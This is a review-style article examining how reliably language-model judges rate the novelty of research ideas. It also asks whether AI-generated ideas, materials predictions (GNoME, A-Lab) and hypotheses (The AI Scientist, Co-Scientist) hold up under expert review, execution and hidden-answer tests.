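The prompt also affects comparisons between generators. Sternlicht and colleagues had the judges compare ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with those from the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and ties not counted as wins, Opus won 38% of the pairs under the standard prompt and 67% under the prompt in which reviewers had found one idea novel. A developer could choose either prompt in good faith, but only the second would support the claim that Opus had more novel ideas. The figures from the three GPT judges moved by at most 7.1 points.

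### Does it matter if the labels are wrong?

The scores with generated ideas depend on the assumption that each idea is less novel than the human paper paired with it. Sternlicht and colleagues tried to make this assumption safe by using the conference's top papers and a model that was no longer at the frontier, had no access to the literature, and was given only one attempt.

The professor judged 30 pairs to check this assumption. They included all 21 that Opus 4.6 had not got right with the standard prompt, four of its errors on ideas from GPT-5.4, and five that it had got right. Without knowing where the ideas came from, the professor chose the human one every time and considered none of the generated ideas novel. This is good evidence for the labels because it covers the pairs where they were most likely to be wrong. But it is one person's opinion, and a professor may recognise machine-written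 abstracts.

The instability would remain even if many labels were wrong. Suppose a judge has accuracy *A*₁ with one prompt and *A*₂ with another on the same pairs, and its verdict differs on a proportion *d* of them. Then, for any set of labels,

|*A*₁ − *A*₂| ≤ *d*,

because a pair can contribute to the difference only if the verdict on it changes. GPT-5.4's verdict changed on 86 of the 154 pairs, or 55.8%. Relabelling the pairs could alter which prompt looks better, but not the number of changes.

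The team concludes that two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. This is strictly true only if the two prompts contain the same question, and "which idea did reviewers find novel?" differs slightly from "which idea is novel?". Still, someone using either prompt to measure novelty would interpret the answers the same way.

### Why retrieval and reasoning help so little

A judge might do better with more information. Giving each pairwise judge five abstracts of related work raised the scores of the two weakest Claude models by 10.7 points on the version with generated ideas, but the other four models' scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.3 points.

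To find out why, Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which GPT-5.4 gave the right pointwise verdict without the abstracts and the wrong one with them. The errors went in both directions:

- One paper combined two known techniques for measuring the distance between probability distributions, and its reviewers praised the combination. When the judge saw one abstract about each technique, it dismissed the paper as "a direct combination of existing ingredients".
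- One generated idea was to link taste and smell with images, text and molecular structure. At first the judge correctly called this a broad composition of known components. After reading five abstracts, none of which covered the whole idea, it called the idea novel.

The prompt may have encouraged the second error by defining novelty in relation to the papers provided.

A better search did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that could search for any number of papers, scored 78 on the pointwise version with generated ideas, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Two judges designed specifically to assess novelty also scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest general-purpose setup.

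Reducing the models' reasoning effort usually made little difference. It even raised GPT-5.4's pointwise scores by about six points.

### When experts disagree with the judges

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) studies research questions instead of complete ideas. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that models reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. Six models then read the background papers for each question and wrote five new ones. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated each question from 0 to 3 for originality, for addressing a gap in the background papers, and for not being obvious.

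GPT-5.5's best question beat the human one for non-obviousness in 44.5% of cases when Gemini rated the questions separately, and in 79.3% when it rated all six together. The comparison favors GPT-5.5, though, because it sets the best of five questions against one. If each of the six were equally likely to be rated highest, the best of the five would win five times in six, or 83% of the time.

The comparison with experts is more informative. On 50 sets of background papers, two experts compared the human question with GPT-5.5's best one, without knowing which was which:

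| Who compared them | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the human question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The experts preferred the human questions, while the judges preferred the machine's. If the judges' own scores determined which of the five machine questions was "best", we should expect some of this gap, because a question chosen that way is likely to appeal more to the judges than to anyone else. But that can't explain why both experts preferred the human question to a machine question picked from five.

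The experts did not agree closely with each other either. They gave the same answer on 60% of the sets, but their preferences were lopsided enough that they would have agreed on about half by chance. Each expert agreed with each judge only two to four percentage points more often than chance, given their overall preferences. So the experts' overall preference is clearer than their judgment of any particular question.

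The experts complained that many of the generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. For example, a question might ask only whether a small change to one paper's method would improve it. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges directly about this, Gemini found the human question less tied to its sources in 41 of the same 50 sets, and DeepSeek in 45. The judges could detect this problem but did not count it against a question's novelty.

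Sinhahajari and colleagues argue that narrowness strongly predicts the experts' choices, since the first expert preferred the question judged less narrow 72% to 76% of the time. But that expert and the judges both picked the human question in most cases, so they would agree 66% to 71% of the time by chance. The second expert agreed with the judges slightly less often than chance. Narrowness may have put the experts off, but these figures don't show that it explains their individual choices.

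The judges may have been rewarding unfamiliar wording. Measured with two embedding models, the generated questions were less similar to the background papers than the human ones were, even though they were narrower. The scoring guide gave full marks for originality to a framing absent from the background papers, so a question about a detail of one paper could score highly if its wording was unfamiliar. When the team changed the instructions so that Gemini wrote broader questions, Gemini's average rating of their originality fell from 2.39 to 1.90. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by changing only the wording and seeing whether the rating rises.

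A much larger survey found a similar preference for machine-generated work. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists who had written preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to rate hypotheses that models had generated from the puzzles in their papers. The scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. No language-model judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with theirs on any dimension. The judges also rated the machine's hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, with Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring them 6.67 to 4.36 on a nine-point scale. The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses, so this preference cannot be compared with theirs.

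Bao and colleagues had models choose between two hypotheses from the same paper. The models agreed with the author only 53% to 61% of the time, and rewording the question in a logically equivalent way changed their preferences. Models scored over 80% on human papers at ICLR, but those pairs came from opposite ends of the ratings. The hypotheses in the Bao study all addressed the same puzzle, which is closer to the choice a generator has to make.

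### Good reasons, poor scores

Pointwise judges also err by avoiding harsh or enthusiastic ratings. Schopf and Färber (2026) demonstrated this in *Is this Idea Novel?* with RINoBench, a collection of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They kept only papers on which the reviewers' novelty scores differed by at most one point, and converted the average scores to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). They asked seven models to predict each idea's score and give reasons, using an average of 25 abstracts of related work.

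GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1, at 17.2 out of 100. None of the models correctly identified a single idea with a score of 1, and they mostly answered 3 or 4. The published distribution of scores in the test makes it possible to compare GPT-5 with two methods that don't read the ideas at all:

| Method | Macro-F1 | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| Always answer 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |
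| Choose from 1 to 5 at random | about 18.5 | 1.44 |

Always answering 3 gives a smaller average error than any of the seven models achieved, though Schopf and Färber take the models' average error of about one point as a sign that they were only slightly off. A judge that gives nearly everything a middling score can look fairly accurate and still be almost useless for finding the best ideas or rejecting the worst.

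The models' explanations were much better than their scores. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, and rarely included unsupported claims. These percentages are probably too high, because the formula divides the number of matching points in the model's explanation by the number in the reviewers' and caps the result at 100%, so a model can raise its percentage by making the same point in several ways. Even so, the models evidently noticed much of what the reviewers noticed but failed to turn it into the right score, so a sensible explanation does not guarantee an equally good score.

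Written assessments also have weaknesses. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the novelty claims from the introductions of 1,684 language-processing papers and compared the models' assessments with the reviewers' comments. No model covered more than 27% of the reviewers' points. Coverage was much lower than in RINoBench, partly because the models saw only the claims, except in runs that added retrieved papers, and partly because the matching was stricter.

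The models' assessments matched the authors' claims more closely than the reviewers' did. On a five-point measure of this match, GPT-4o scored 3.70 and the human reviewers 2.79. Wu and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of understanding, but a model can also get one by repeating what the authors said. GPT-4o exaggerated the papers' contributions and made fewer negative comments than the reviewers. SEA-S, a model trained on peer reviews, made more negative comments than the reviewers, sometimes by inventing faults. A judge that tends to repeat claims of novelty may rate ideas as more novel when their generator describes them as unprecedented.

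### Would newer judges do better?

Few of these results involve the latest models. The newest main judges in the ICLR study were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, RQ-Bench used Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and RINoBench and NovBench used nothing newer than GPT-5. *Think-Probe-Respond* (August 2026) reported that six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, still tended strongly toward middling scores on RINoBench.

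Some evidence suggests that language models are getting better at judging novelty. In the ICLR study, each newer GPT model did better than the last at pairwise judging with generated ideas, though GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.1 at pointwise judging.

More recent judges can still disagree with each other. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rate ideas from five models. Both judges ranked the models in broadly the same order on the average of four ratings, including novelty. But Astra's novelty ratings for its own ideas averaged 0.57 points higher than Opus's on a scale from 0 to 5. For ideas from GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was between 0.17 and 0.38. Astra may favour its own ideas, or it may give better ideas more credit than Opus does.

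Training may also improve a model's judgments. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the preferences of the scientists in their survey, and it outperformed the best general-purpose judges by up to 27%. So at least part of what experts value can be learned from their choices.

Repeating the old tests with new models would not settle the matter. A valid test would need several things that the existing ones lack or have only in part:

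- The expert verdicts must be newer than the judge's training data. The ICLR 2026 reviews appeared in November 2025, so a recent model may have read them.
- Several experts should rate each generated idea. As generators improve, it becomes less safe to assume that their ideas are not novel, and one expert is not enough when experts disagree this much.
- The ideas should include close calls, not just the best and worst papers at a conference.
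- The evaluators should choose several reasonable prompts beforehand, swap the order of each pair, and report the ties and the worst result as well as the best.
- Some ideas should have a known predecessor in the literature, so that the evaluators can see whether the judge finds it and changes its verdict.

The models would not be the main obstacle. Sternlicht and colleagues spent about $15,000 on their models, including abandoned runs. At ten minutes a pair, three experts would need 77 hours in total to each label all 154 pairs, which is a lot of work for volunteers but not much for a field that relies on model judges.

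## Do ideas rated as novel hold up when tested?

Studies of model judges usually treat experts' ratings as the correct answers, but experts disagree with each other, and a rating of an untried idea is partly a guess about how it will turn out. One way to check the ratings is to carry out the ideas and have experts rate them again.

### A blind comparison

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. Forty-nine of them each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as reducing bias. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied a proposal on the same topic for each human one. The agent generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. Si also hand-picked a third group of proposals from the agent's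 output.

A model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring each proposal from 1 to 10. The averages were:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
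| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored 0.8 points higher on novelty, or about 0.45 standard deviations. The difference remained significant when the team averaged the scores for each idea, or compared each reviewer's scores for the two kinds of idea. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

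The study compared the agent's highest-ranked ideas, chosen from thousands, with human ideas that were not the researchers' best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 researchers came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half and tested whether one half could predict which ideas the other would put in the top or bottom quarter. The reviewers agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 66% in an experiment at the NeurIPS conference and 71.9% for submissions to ICLR 2024, where reviewers had results to read.

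The spread of the scores gives a rough estimate of how much noise they contain. Let *B* be the variance between ideas and *W* the variance between reviewers of the same idea. Individual scores then have variance *B* + *W*, while averages over *n* reviewers have variance

*B* + *W*/*n*.

For the AI ideas, the standard deviation of novelty was 1.76 for individual scores and 1.39 for each idea's average score, with about 2.2 reviews per idea. Solving the two equations gives *B* ≈ 1.0 and *W* ≈ 2.1, so differences between ideas account for only about 30% of the variance in individual scores. For the human ideas, they account for about 15%. A single novelty score therefore depends more on the reviewer than on the idea. With over a hundred reviews in each group, the study could detect a difference between the groups, but two or three reviews are a poor guide to whether a particular idea is novel.

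In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) had 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rate 4,451 ideas from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"). GPT-4 had written each idea as a possible collaboration between the rater and an unnamed colleague, based on their recent papers. The average rating was 2.40 and the most common was 1, though about a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5.

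These ratings measure interest, not novelty. Each idea had only one rater, so the data cannot show whether a second group leader would have agreed. Ratings were lower when the colleague's field was further from the rater's own, perhaps because the interdisciplinary ideas were worse or because people prefer ideas close to their own work.

For some of the ideas, Gu and Krenn gave GPT-4 a pair of concepts that a model predicted would attract citations if combined. These ideas received an average rating of 2.35, compared with 2.45 for ideas from random pairs and 2.41 for ideas generated without a pair. So predicted citations, an obvious candidate for measuring importance, did not help find ideas that these scientists wanted to think about.

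They later ran a small comparison in which six group leaders rated ideas without knowing their source. The average rating was 2.47 for ideas by PhD students, 2.50 for those by GPT-4 and 2.58 for those by GPT-5.2, with the differences within the margin of error. The students had ten minutes per idea and no internet access, which makes the models' similar scores less impressive.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

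In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the earlier study. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing its source. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and submitted their code and a short paper. Another 58 researchers wrote 181 blind reviews. The table gives the average scores for the same ideas before and after execution.

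| | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Novelty scores fell by 1.05 points for the AI ideas and by 0.01 for the human ideas. This difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.025), and the differences for the other three scores are larger.

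After testing, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ideas on every measure, but this reversal is much less certain than the drop in the AI ideas' scores. The human ideas were significantly ahead on everything in the table except novelty when Si and colleagues counted every review separately, but none of the differences was significant when they used one average per idea. Using averages is safer because reviews of the same project are not independent.

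The researchers who carried out the ideas could not alter the proposed methods, and the team checked every change they requested. They made about three changes per idea, to details such as the datasets, models or measures of success. One AI idea called for a dataset that did not exist. Six others proposed costly studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. A reviewer of one of these six proposals had singled out its planned work with native speakers as a possible major contribution. But leaving out all six ideas did not change the conclusions.

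This makes the fall in novelty rather strange. If the method didn't change, its relation to earlier work didn't either, except for any papers published between the two reviews, and those could have affected the human ideas too. So at least one set of novelty scores must have been wrong. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because nobody had selected these AI ideas for their high scores, and their initial average was close to the average for all the AI ideas.

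The first reviewers may have given credit for unfamiliar combinations that looked ordinary once they were written out in code. Or the second reviewers may have given lower novelty scores because the results were disappointing. Their form defined novelty partly as bringing "fresh insights", which a method that fails is less likely to do. Showing a third group the finished papers without their results would help separate these explanations.

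An idea's novelty score before execution was also almost uncorrelated with its score afterwards (−0.02 for the AI ideas and −0.08 for the human ones). But with only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4, and noisy ratings would make even a close relationship look weaker. The study is good evidence that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but weak evidence on whether the AI ideas they rated highest were better than the rest.

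Another weakness is that only 43 of the 66 researchers who signed up finished, although just one dropout blamed the idea, which was too vague to carry out. All the ideas also concerned prompting and came from a 2024 model, so the drop may be larger or smaller for current generators. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ideas from GPT-5.5 as "novel-but-empty", with high novelty but much lower quality. This looks like the same pattern, but model judges gave the ratings and nobody carried out the ideas.

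### What does passing peer review show?

Some systems test their own ideas. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe The AI Scientist, which proposes a machine-learning idea, searches for similar work, runs the experiments and writes a paper. With the organisers' permission, they submitted three of its papers to a 2025 ICLR workshop on ideas that had unexpectedly failed.

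People chose the papers but did not edit them. The team kept the most promising outputs at each stage and selected the final three for their relevance to the workshop, working code and correct formatting. Lu and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that a machine wrote the papers, but the success rate of one in three applies to papers picked by hand. The rate for everything the system wrote would presumably be lower.

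Three of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI. The reviewers knew that some did, but not which ones. They gave one of the three scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45%. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise. The other two fell short of the bar for acceptance.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, at least one of three ordinary papers would be accepted 97% of the time. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says that "a mediocre graduate student" could have done as well.

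Lu and colleagues present the accepted paper as a milestone, but concede that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. They also claim that the system's papers improve with newer models and more computing time, based on scores from an automated reviewer. On papers published after its training data ended, this reviewer predicted conference decisions with a balanced accuracy of 66%, which is similar to how well human reviewers agree with each other. However, its scores measure whether a paper would be accepted rather than whether its idea is new.

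Critics traced the accepted paper's central idea to a 2015 publication. The connection came out only later, although The AI Scientist is designed to discard ideas that are too close to existing work and three reviewers had read the paper. Acceptance means that three people in the field found the paper competent and relevant enough for a workshop. It is not strong evidence that the idea is new, because a reviewer who knows of no predecessor has usually just done one more search that found nothing, and probably a brief one. It is also not strong evidence that the result is correct, since reviewers seldom repeat the experiments.

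Outside scientists were unenthusiastic. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, called the approach "agentic and without any real novelty", though she meant the system, not the ideas in its papers. Jeff Clune, who helped build the system, told Scientific American that some of its ideas seemed truly creative but that it struggled to carry them out. Poor execution can't be the whole problem with machine-made ideas, because capable researchers carried out the ideas in the 2025 study and the AI ideas' scores still fell more than the human ideas' scores.

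### Crystals predicted by the million

In materials science, a prediction can fail in a furnace. A program proposes a crystal, specifying its elements and where the atoms sit, and a chemist tries to make it. The usual test before that is a calculation of stability. If *E* is the energy per atom of the proposed crystal and *C* is the lowest energy per atom of any mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition, then the crystal should be stable if

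*E* − *C* < 0.

Chemists call the boundary formed by the lowest energies the convex hull, and describe a stable crystal as lying on or below it.

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million structures below the previously known hull, and listed almost 400,000 as stable. In Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023), team leader Ekin Dogus Cubuk said GNoME had learned from crystals with up to four elements but could find new ones with five or six. Those crystals were certainly new to the system. DeepMind also described the whole set as a tenfold expansion in the stable materials "known to humanity".

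Two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), examined this claim in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* They looked for compounds that were new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. They drew ten entries at random from the 384,870 in the stable set and found that each corresponded to a known structure. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than 74% of the entries had such a counterpart, the chance of finding one for all ten would be less than 5%.

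A compound can have a known structure even if nobody has made that exact compound before. Many entries replaced one element with a chemically similar one, or assigned two similar elements to separate places in a familiar crystal. Cheetham and Seshadri don't count a trivial extension of a known compound as novel, so they object mostly that the predictions were trivial. One of the ten impressed them, a new composition in a well-known family of alloys.

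They also doubted that many of the crystals could exist as described. The calculations assume absolute zero, at which every atom has a fixed place. At the temperatures where chemists make these compounds, similar elements such as terbium and samarium tend to occupy the same sites at random. The resulting crystal is more symmetrical than the predicted one and often a variant of a known material. About 42,000 entries contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which limits their usefulness.

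Chemists have tested only a small proportion of AI's predictions of stable structures. *From prediction to realization*, a review of the field, reports that AI had predicted millions of these structures and that people had made several hundred of them.

### The A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, was supposed to speed this up. Its robots mix and heat powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software checks whether the target compound has formed and adjusts the recipe if it hasn't. In 2023 the lab's builders announced that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. They later raised the total to 43 with some human help.

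In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined all 43 materials and concluded that none was new. In their view, about two thirds were probably known compounds in which elements share sites at random, and the software had mistaken them for the predicted ordered versions. They thought others were mixtures of known compounds, or had been correctly identified but already reported.

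Part of the problem was the test for novelty. The A-Lab's builders had selected targets marked as "theoretical" in the Materials Project database, meaning they were absent from the main collection of experimental crystal structures. But the Materials Project has no entries for disordered crystals, and the experimental collection is missing many that people have made. A search of these two sources would therefore tend to miss the compounds that the A-Lab was most likely to produce by accident.

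Leeman and colleagues also object to testing for truth by looking only for evidence that confirms a new compound. Ordered and disordered versions of a compound can produce nearly identical X-ray patterns, so a good match with the predicted pattern is not enough. Researchers also have to show that known compounds, or mixtures of them, would match less well. In this case truth and novelty can't be judged separately, because an error about what is in the sample is also an error about whether it is new.

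Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied for the A-Lab in *Author Correction* (2026). They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the reanalysis. The team concluded that the system had been right about 36 of 40 reported successes and that the other four were inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises the amended result as 36 compounds made from 57 targets.

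Szymanski and colleagues explained that by "novel" they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The claim has thus changed from materials new to the scientific record to materials new to the system. Prime numbers were new to AM in the same sense, which is why finding them did not count as a discovery.

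The correction did not end the dispute about what the A-Lab made. Its builders count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, but Leeman's team considers it a different material, and usually a known one. Further measurements will not settle the number of successes until both sides agree on what counts as the same compound.

### Testing predictions nobody had tried

More recent systems have tested their own predictions more strictly. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes SynAgent, in which language-model agents run an automated laboratory. The agents state a hypothesis and test it under conditions where they expect failure as well as success, which addresses the complaint about seeking only confirmation. In 18 experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, the agents found an abrupt temperature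 threshold and a narrow range, from 650 to 690 °C, that gave the best crystals. These experiments are good evidence about the films, but they can't show whether people who grow such films already knew the range.

A few favourable cases are not enough to estimate how often machine-made hypotheses succeed. Si's team notes that earlier work, including the paper on Google's hypothesis-generating system, AI co-scientist, had tested only one or two ideas in experiments. The co-scientist also reproduced an unpublished finding, but that is a different kind of test. Published successes are also hard to interpret unless the failures are reported with them.

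Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, published both. In November 2026 they reported trying to make 34 compounds that automated calculations had listed as stable, or nearly so, in three public databases. People chose the targets partly for convenience, since each one had to suit the team's melting method and contain elements they had on hand, so the 34 are not a random sample. The team melted the elements together in an electric arc and analysed the products with X-rays:

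| Result | Targets |
|---|---|
| New compound with a predicted ordered structure | 3 |
| New structure for a composition reported in 1974 | 1 |
| New composition in a structure already known for the same elements | 1 |
| Compound that turned out to be known | 3 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered alloy | 1 |
| Mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| No match with the prediction, and not fully identified | 4 |

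So only three of the 34, or 9%, were both real and new by a strict standard. Each contains platinum and two other elements: gadolinium and germanium, titanium and silicon, or zirconium and silicon. Even this count is slightly generous, because the team accepted a structure if any of the databases predicted it to be the most stable. The gadolinium compound did not form the structure predicted by the database the team had chosen it from.

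Other attempts have had very different results. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all with new compositions, within a single well-understood chemical family. Another team tried to make 15 sulphides and selenides and made none. The success rate evidently depends on which predicted compounds people try to make, so 9% is not an estimate for the databases as a whole.

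Researchers may be able to choose better targets. Eleven of the 34 met three conditions: a low predicted chance of disorder, an energy below the hull in one of the databases, and a structure that calculations showed would not distort spontaneously. Eight of the 11 formed either the predicted structure or a close alternative, and none of the other 23 did. The team derived this rule from the same results, so it needs testing on new compounds.

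The researchers compared each X-ray pattern with those of ordered and disordered versions of the target and of known compounds, and heated the promising samples for a week to see whether they changed. They acknowledged that X-rays can barely distinguish iron from cobalt, which differ by only one electron, so nobody can tell from the patterns whether those elements are ordered in two of the targets.

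The team was less careful about novelty at first, relying mainly on the databases to exclude known compounds when choosing targets. One compound, of yttrium, tin and copper, was in the experimental collection even though the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical", the label the A-Lab had trusted. The team found the papers on the three known compounds and the 1974 report only in a later, more thorough search, with help from the AI model Claude. If they had stopped at the databases, they might have announced as many as eight new compounds instead of three.

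## What does it prove when a system reproduces a hidden discovery?

Making and analysing a new crystal takes weeks, and testing a drug can take years. A backtest is much quicker because people have already made the discovery hidden from the system. AM's rediscovery of the primes was in effect a weak backtest, because Lenat knew the answer when he chose the starting concepts.

### Swanson's missing link

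Don Swanson's 1986 proposal that fish oil might treat Raynaud's disease became the standard target for backtests in medicine. Swanson connected two separate literatures through two intermediate terms, blood viscosity and platelet clumping. He called such links "undiscovered public knowledge", and information scientists now call the search for them literature-based discovery.

Swanson's hypothesis was a real prediction, since nobody knew in 1986 whether fish oil would help people with Raynaud's. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that it helped patients with primary Raynaud's tolerate cold, but not patients whose symptoms came from another disease.

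From the 1990s, researchers wrote programs to find links of this kind and tested whether they could get from Raynaud's to fish oil using only papers published before Swanson's. Several could, but this showed little. If a disease has links to 50 intermediate terms, and each of those has links to 200 substances, a program has up to 10,000 possible suggestions. Its designer must decide which terms to ignore, which kinds of substance to allow and how to rank the rest. A designer who knows that the answer is fish oil has a reason to allow only dietary substances, for example, but a researcher studying a disease with no known answer would not.

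The designers had few established discoveries to practise on, mainly Swanson's fish oil link and his later link between magnesium and migraine. Anyone who adjusts a program until it finds both will end up with settings that suit those two answers, even without cheating.

### A discovery that nobody had published

José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London gave Google's Co-Scientist a better test by using a problem they had solved but not published. Co-Scientist is a system of language-model agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament.

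The problem concerned phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a DNA-filled shell and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of tail usually fits only a narrow range of bacteria. Some pieces of bacterial DNA spread by getting into phages' shells. One family, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), makes its own shells but no tails. Yet cf-PICIs turn up in many bacterial species, and Penadés's group spent years trying to find out how.

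Their experiments showed that a bursting bacterium releases the islands' shells without tails. The shells then attach to loose tails from various phages, and the tail determines which species the DNA can enter.

Costa had first asked Co-Scientist about an unsolved problem in conjugation, the process by which bacteria pass DNA directly to each other. The hypotheses looked good but would have taken months to test, so Penadés suggested asking about a problem they had already solved. Costa and Penadés tell this story in The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, where Costa adds that they had kept their result secret to patent it. The answer was therefore very unlikely to be in the system's training data or anything it could find online.

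Within two days, Co-Scientist had produced its top-ranked hypothesis, that the islands interact with the tails of different phages to reach more hosts. Costa called it "a mirror of the experimental results", according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of Google's paper, says the hypothesis "precisely matched" the main discovery.

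"Precisely" is too strong. In the interview, Penadés says that the output gave only the final picture, without explaining how or when shells and tails come together. When the team asked how the infectious particles would form, "the reply was crap". But Co-Scientist did recommend studying the two proteins that join a shell to a tail, and the lab had already found that these determine which tails a shell can use.

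### How much of the answer was in the question?

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues write that Co-Scientist had "only minimal background information". But this included an earlier paper from Penadés's group, as Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, points out. The paper was *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), and its title already contains much of the answer:

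| Part of the answer | Where it was before the test |
|---|---|
| The islands make their own shells and take only tails from phages | The 2023 paper |
| The islands occur in very different kinds of bacteria | The 2023 paper |
| The tail determines which bacteria a phage can infect | Standard knowledge |
| Separate shells and tails can join up when mixed | Experiments from decades earlier |
| One island can use tails from phages of different species | Unpublished |
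| The shells leave the cell without tails and pick them up outside | Unpublished |

Co-Scientist supplied the fifth part but not the sixth. In 2023, the group assumed that an island could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell. New Scientist suggests that the system may have found the answer because it missed this apparent limitation.

Penadés accepts most of this. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told New Scientist, and he describes Co-Scientist's work as connecting the dots more than thinking of something completely novel. But he thinks the connection was valuable because his own group had failed to make it for years. They assumed that every particle leaving a cell already had a tail, so when their experiments failed, they kept trying new recipient bacteria. Swanson's discovery also consisted entirely of published parts, so the hypothesis shouldn't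 be dismissed on that ground.

Having the right papers was not enough for other systems to make the inference. *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a microbial ecologist's account of the experiment (thinkmicrobe), reports that seven other AI systems received the same information and none proposed the idea. Penadés recalls that one system came close, suggesting that the islands used a single kind of tail that could enter several species. Some systems failed even with access to the team's published answer. However, Co-Scientist had days of computing time, while the others had minutes.

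The team's choice of question helped too. Penadés called the problem "the perfect system to test" because all the pieces were there. He also describes a second hidden-answer test, on why plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria exchange, lack the short sequences that would let phages carry them. His group's unpublished answer was that moving too much would harm a plasmid. Most of Co-Scientist's hypotheses were wrong because they followed the much larger literature that treats mobile DNA as selfish, so a system without one laboratory's assumptions may still reproduce those of the whole field.

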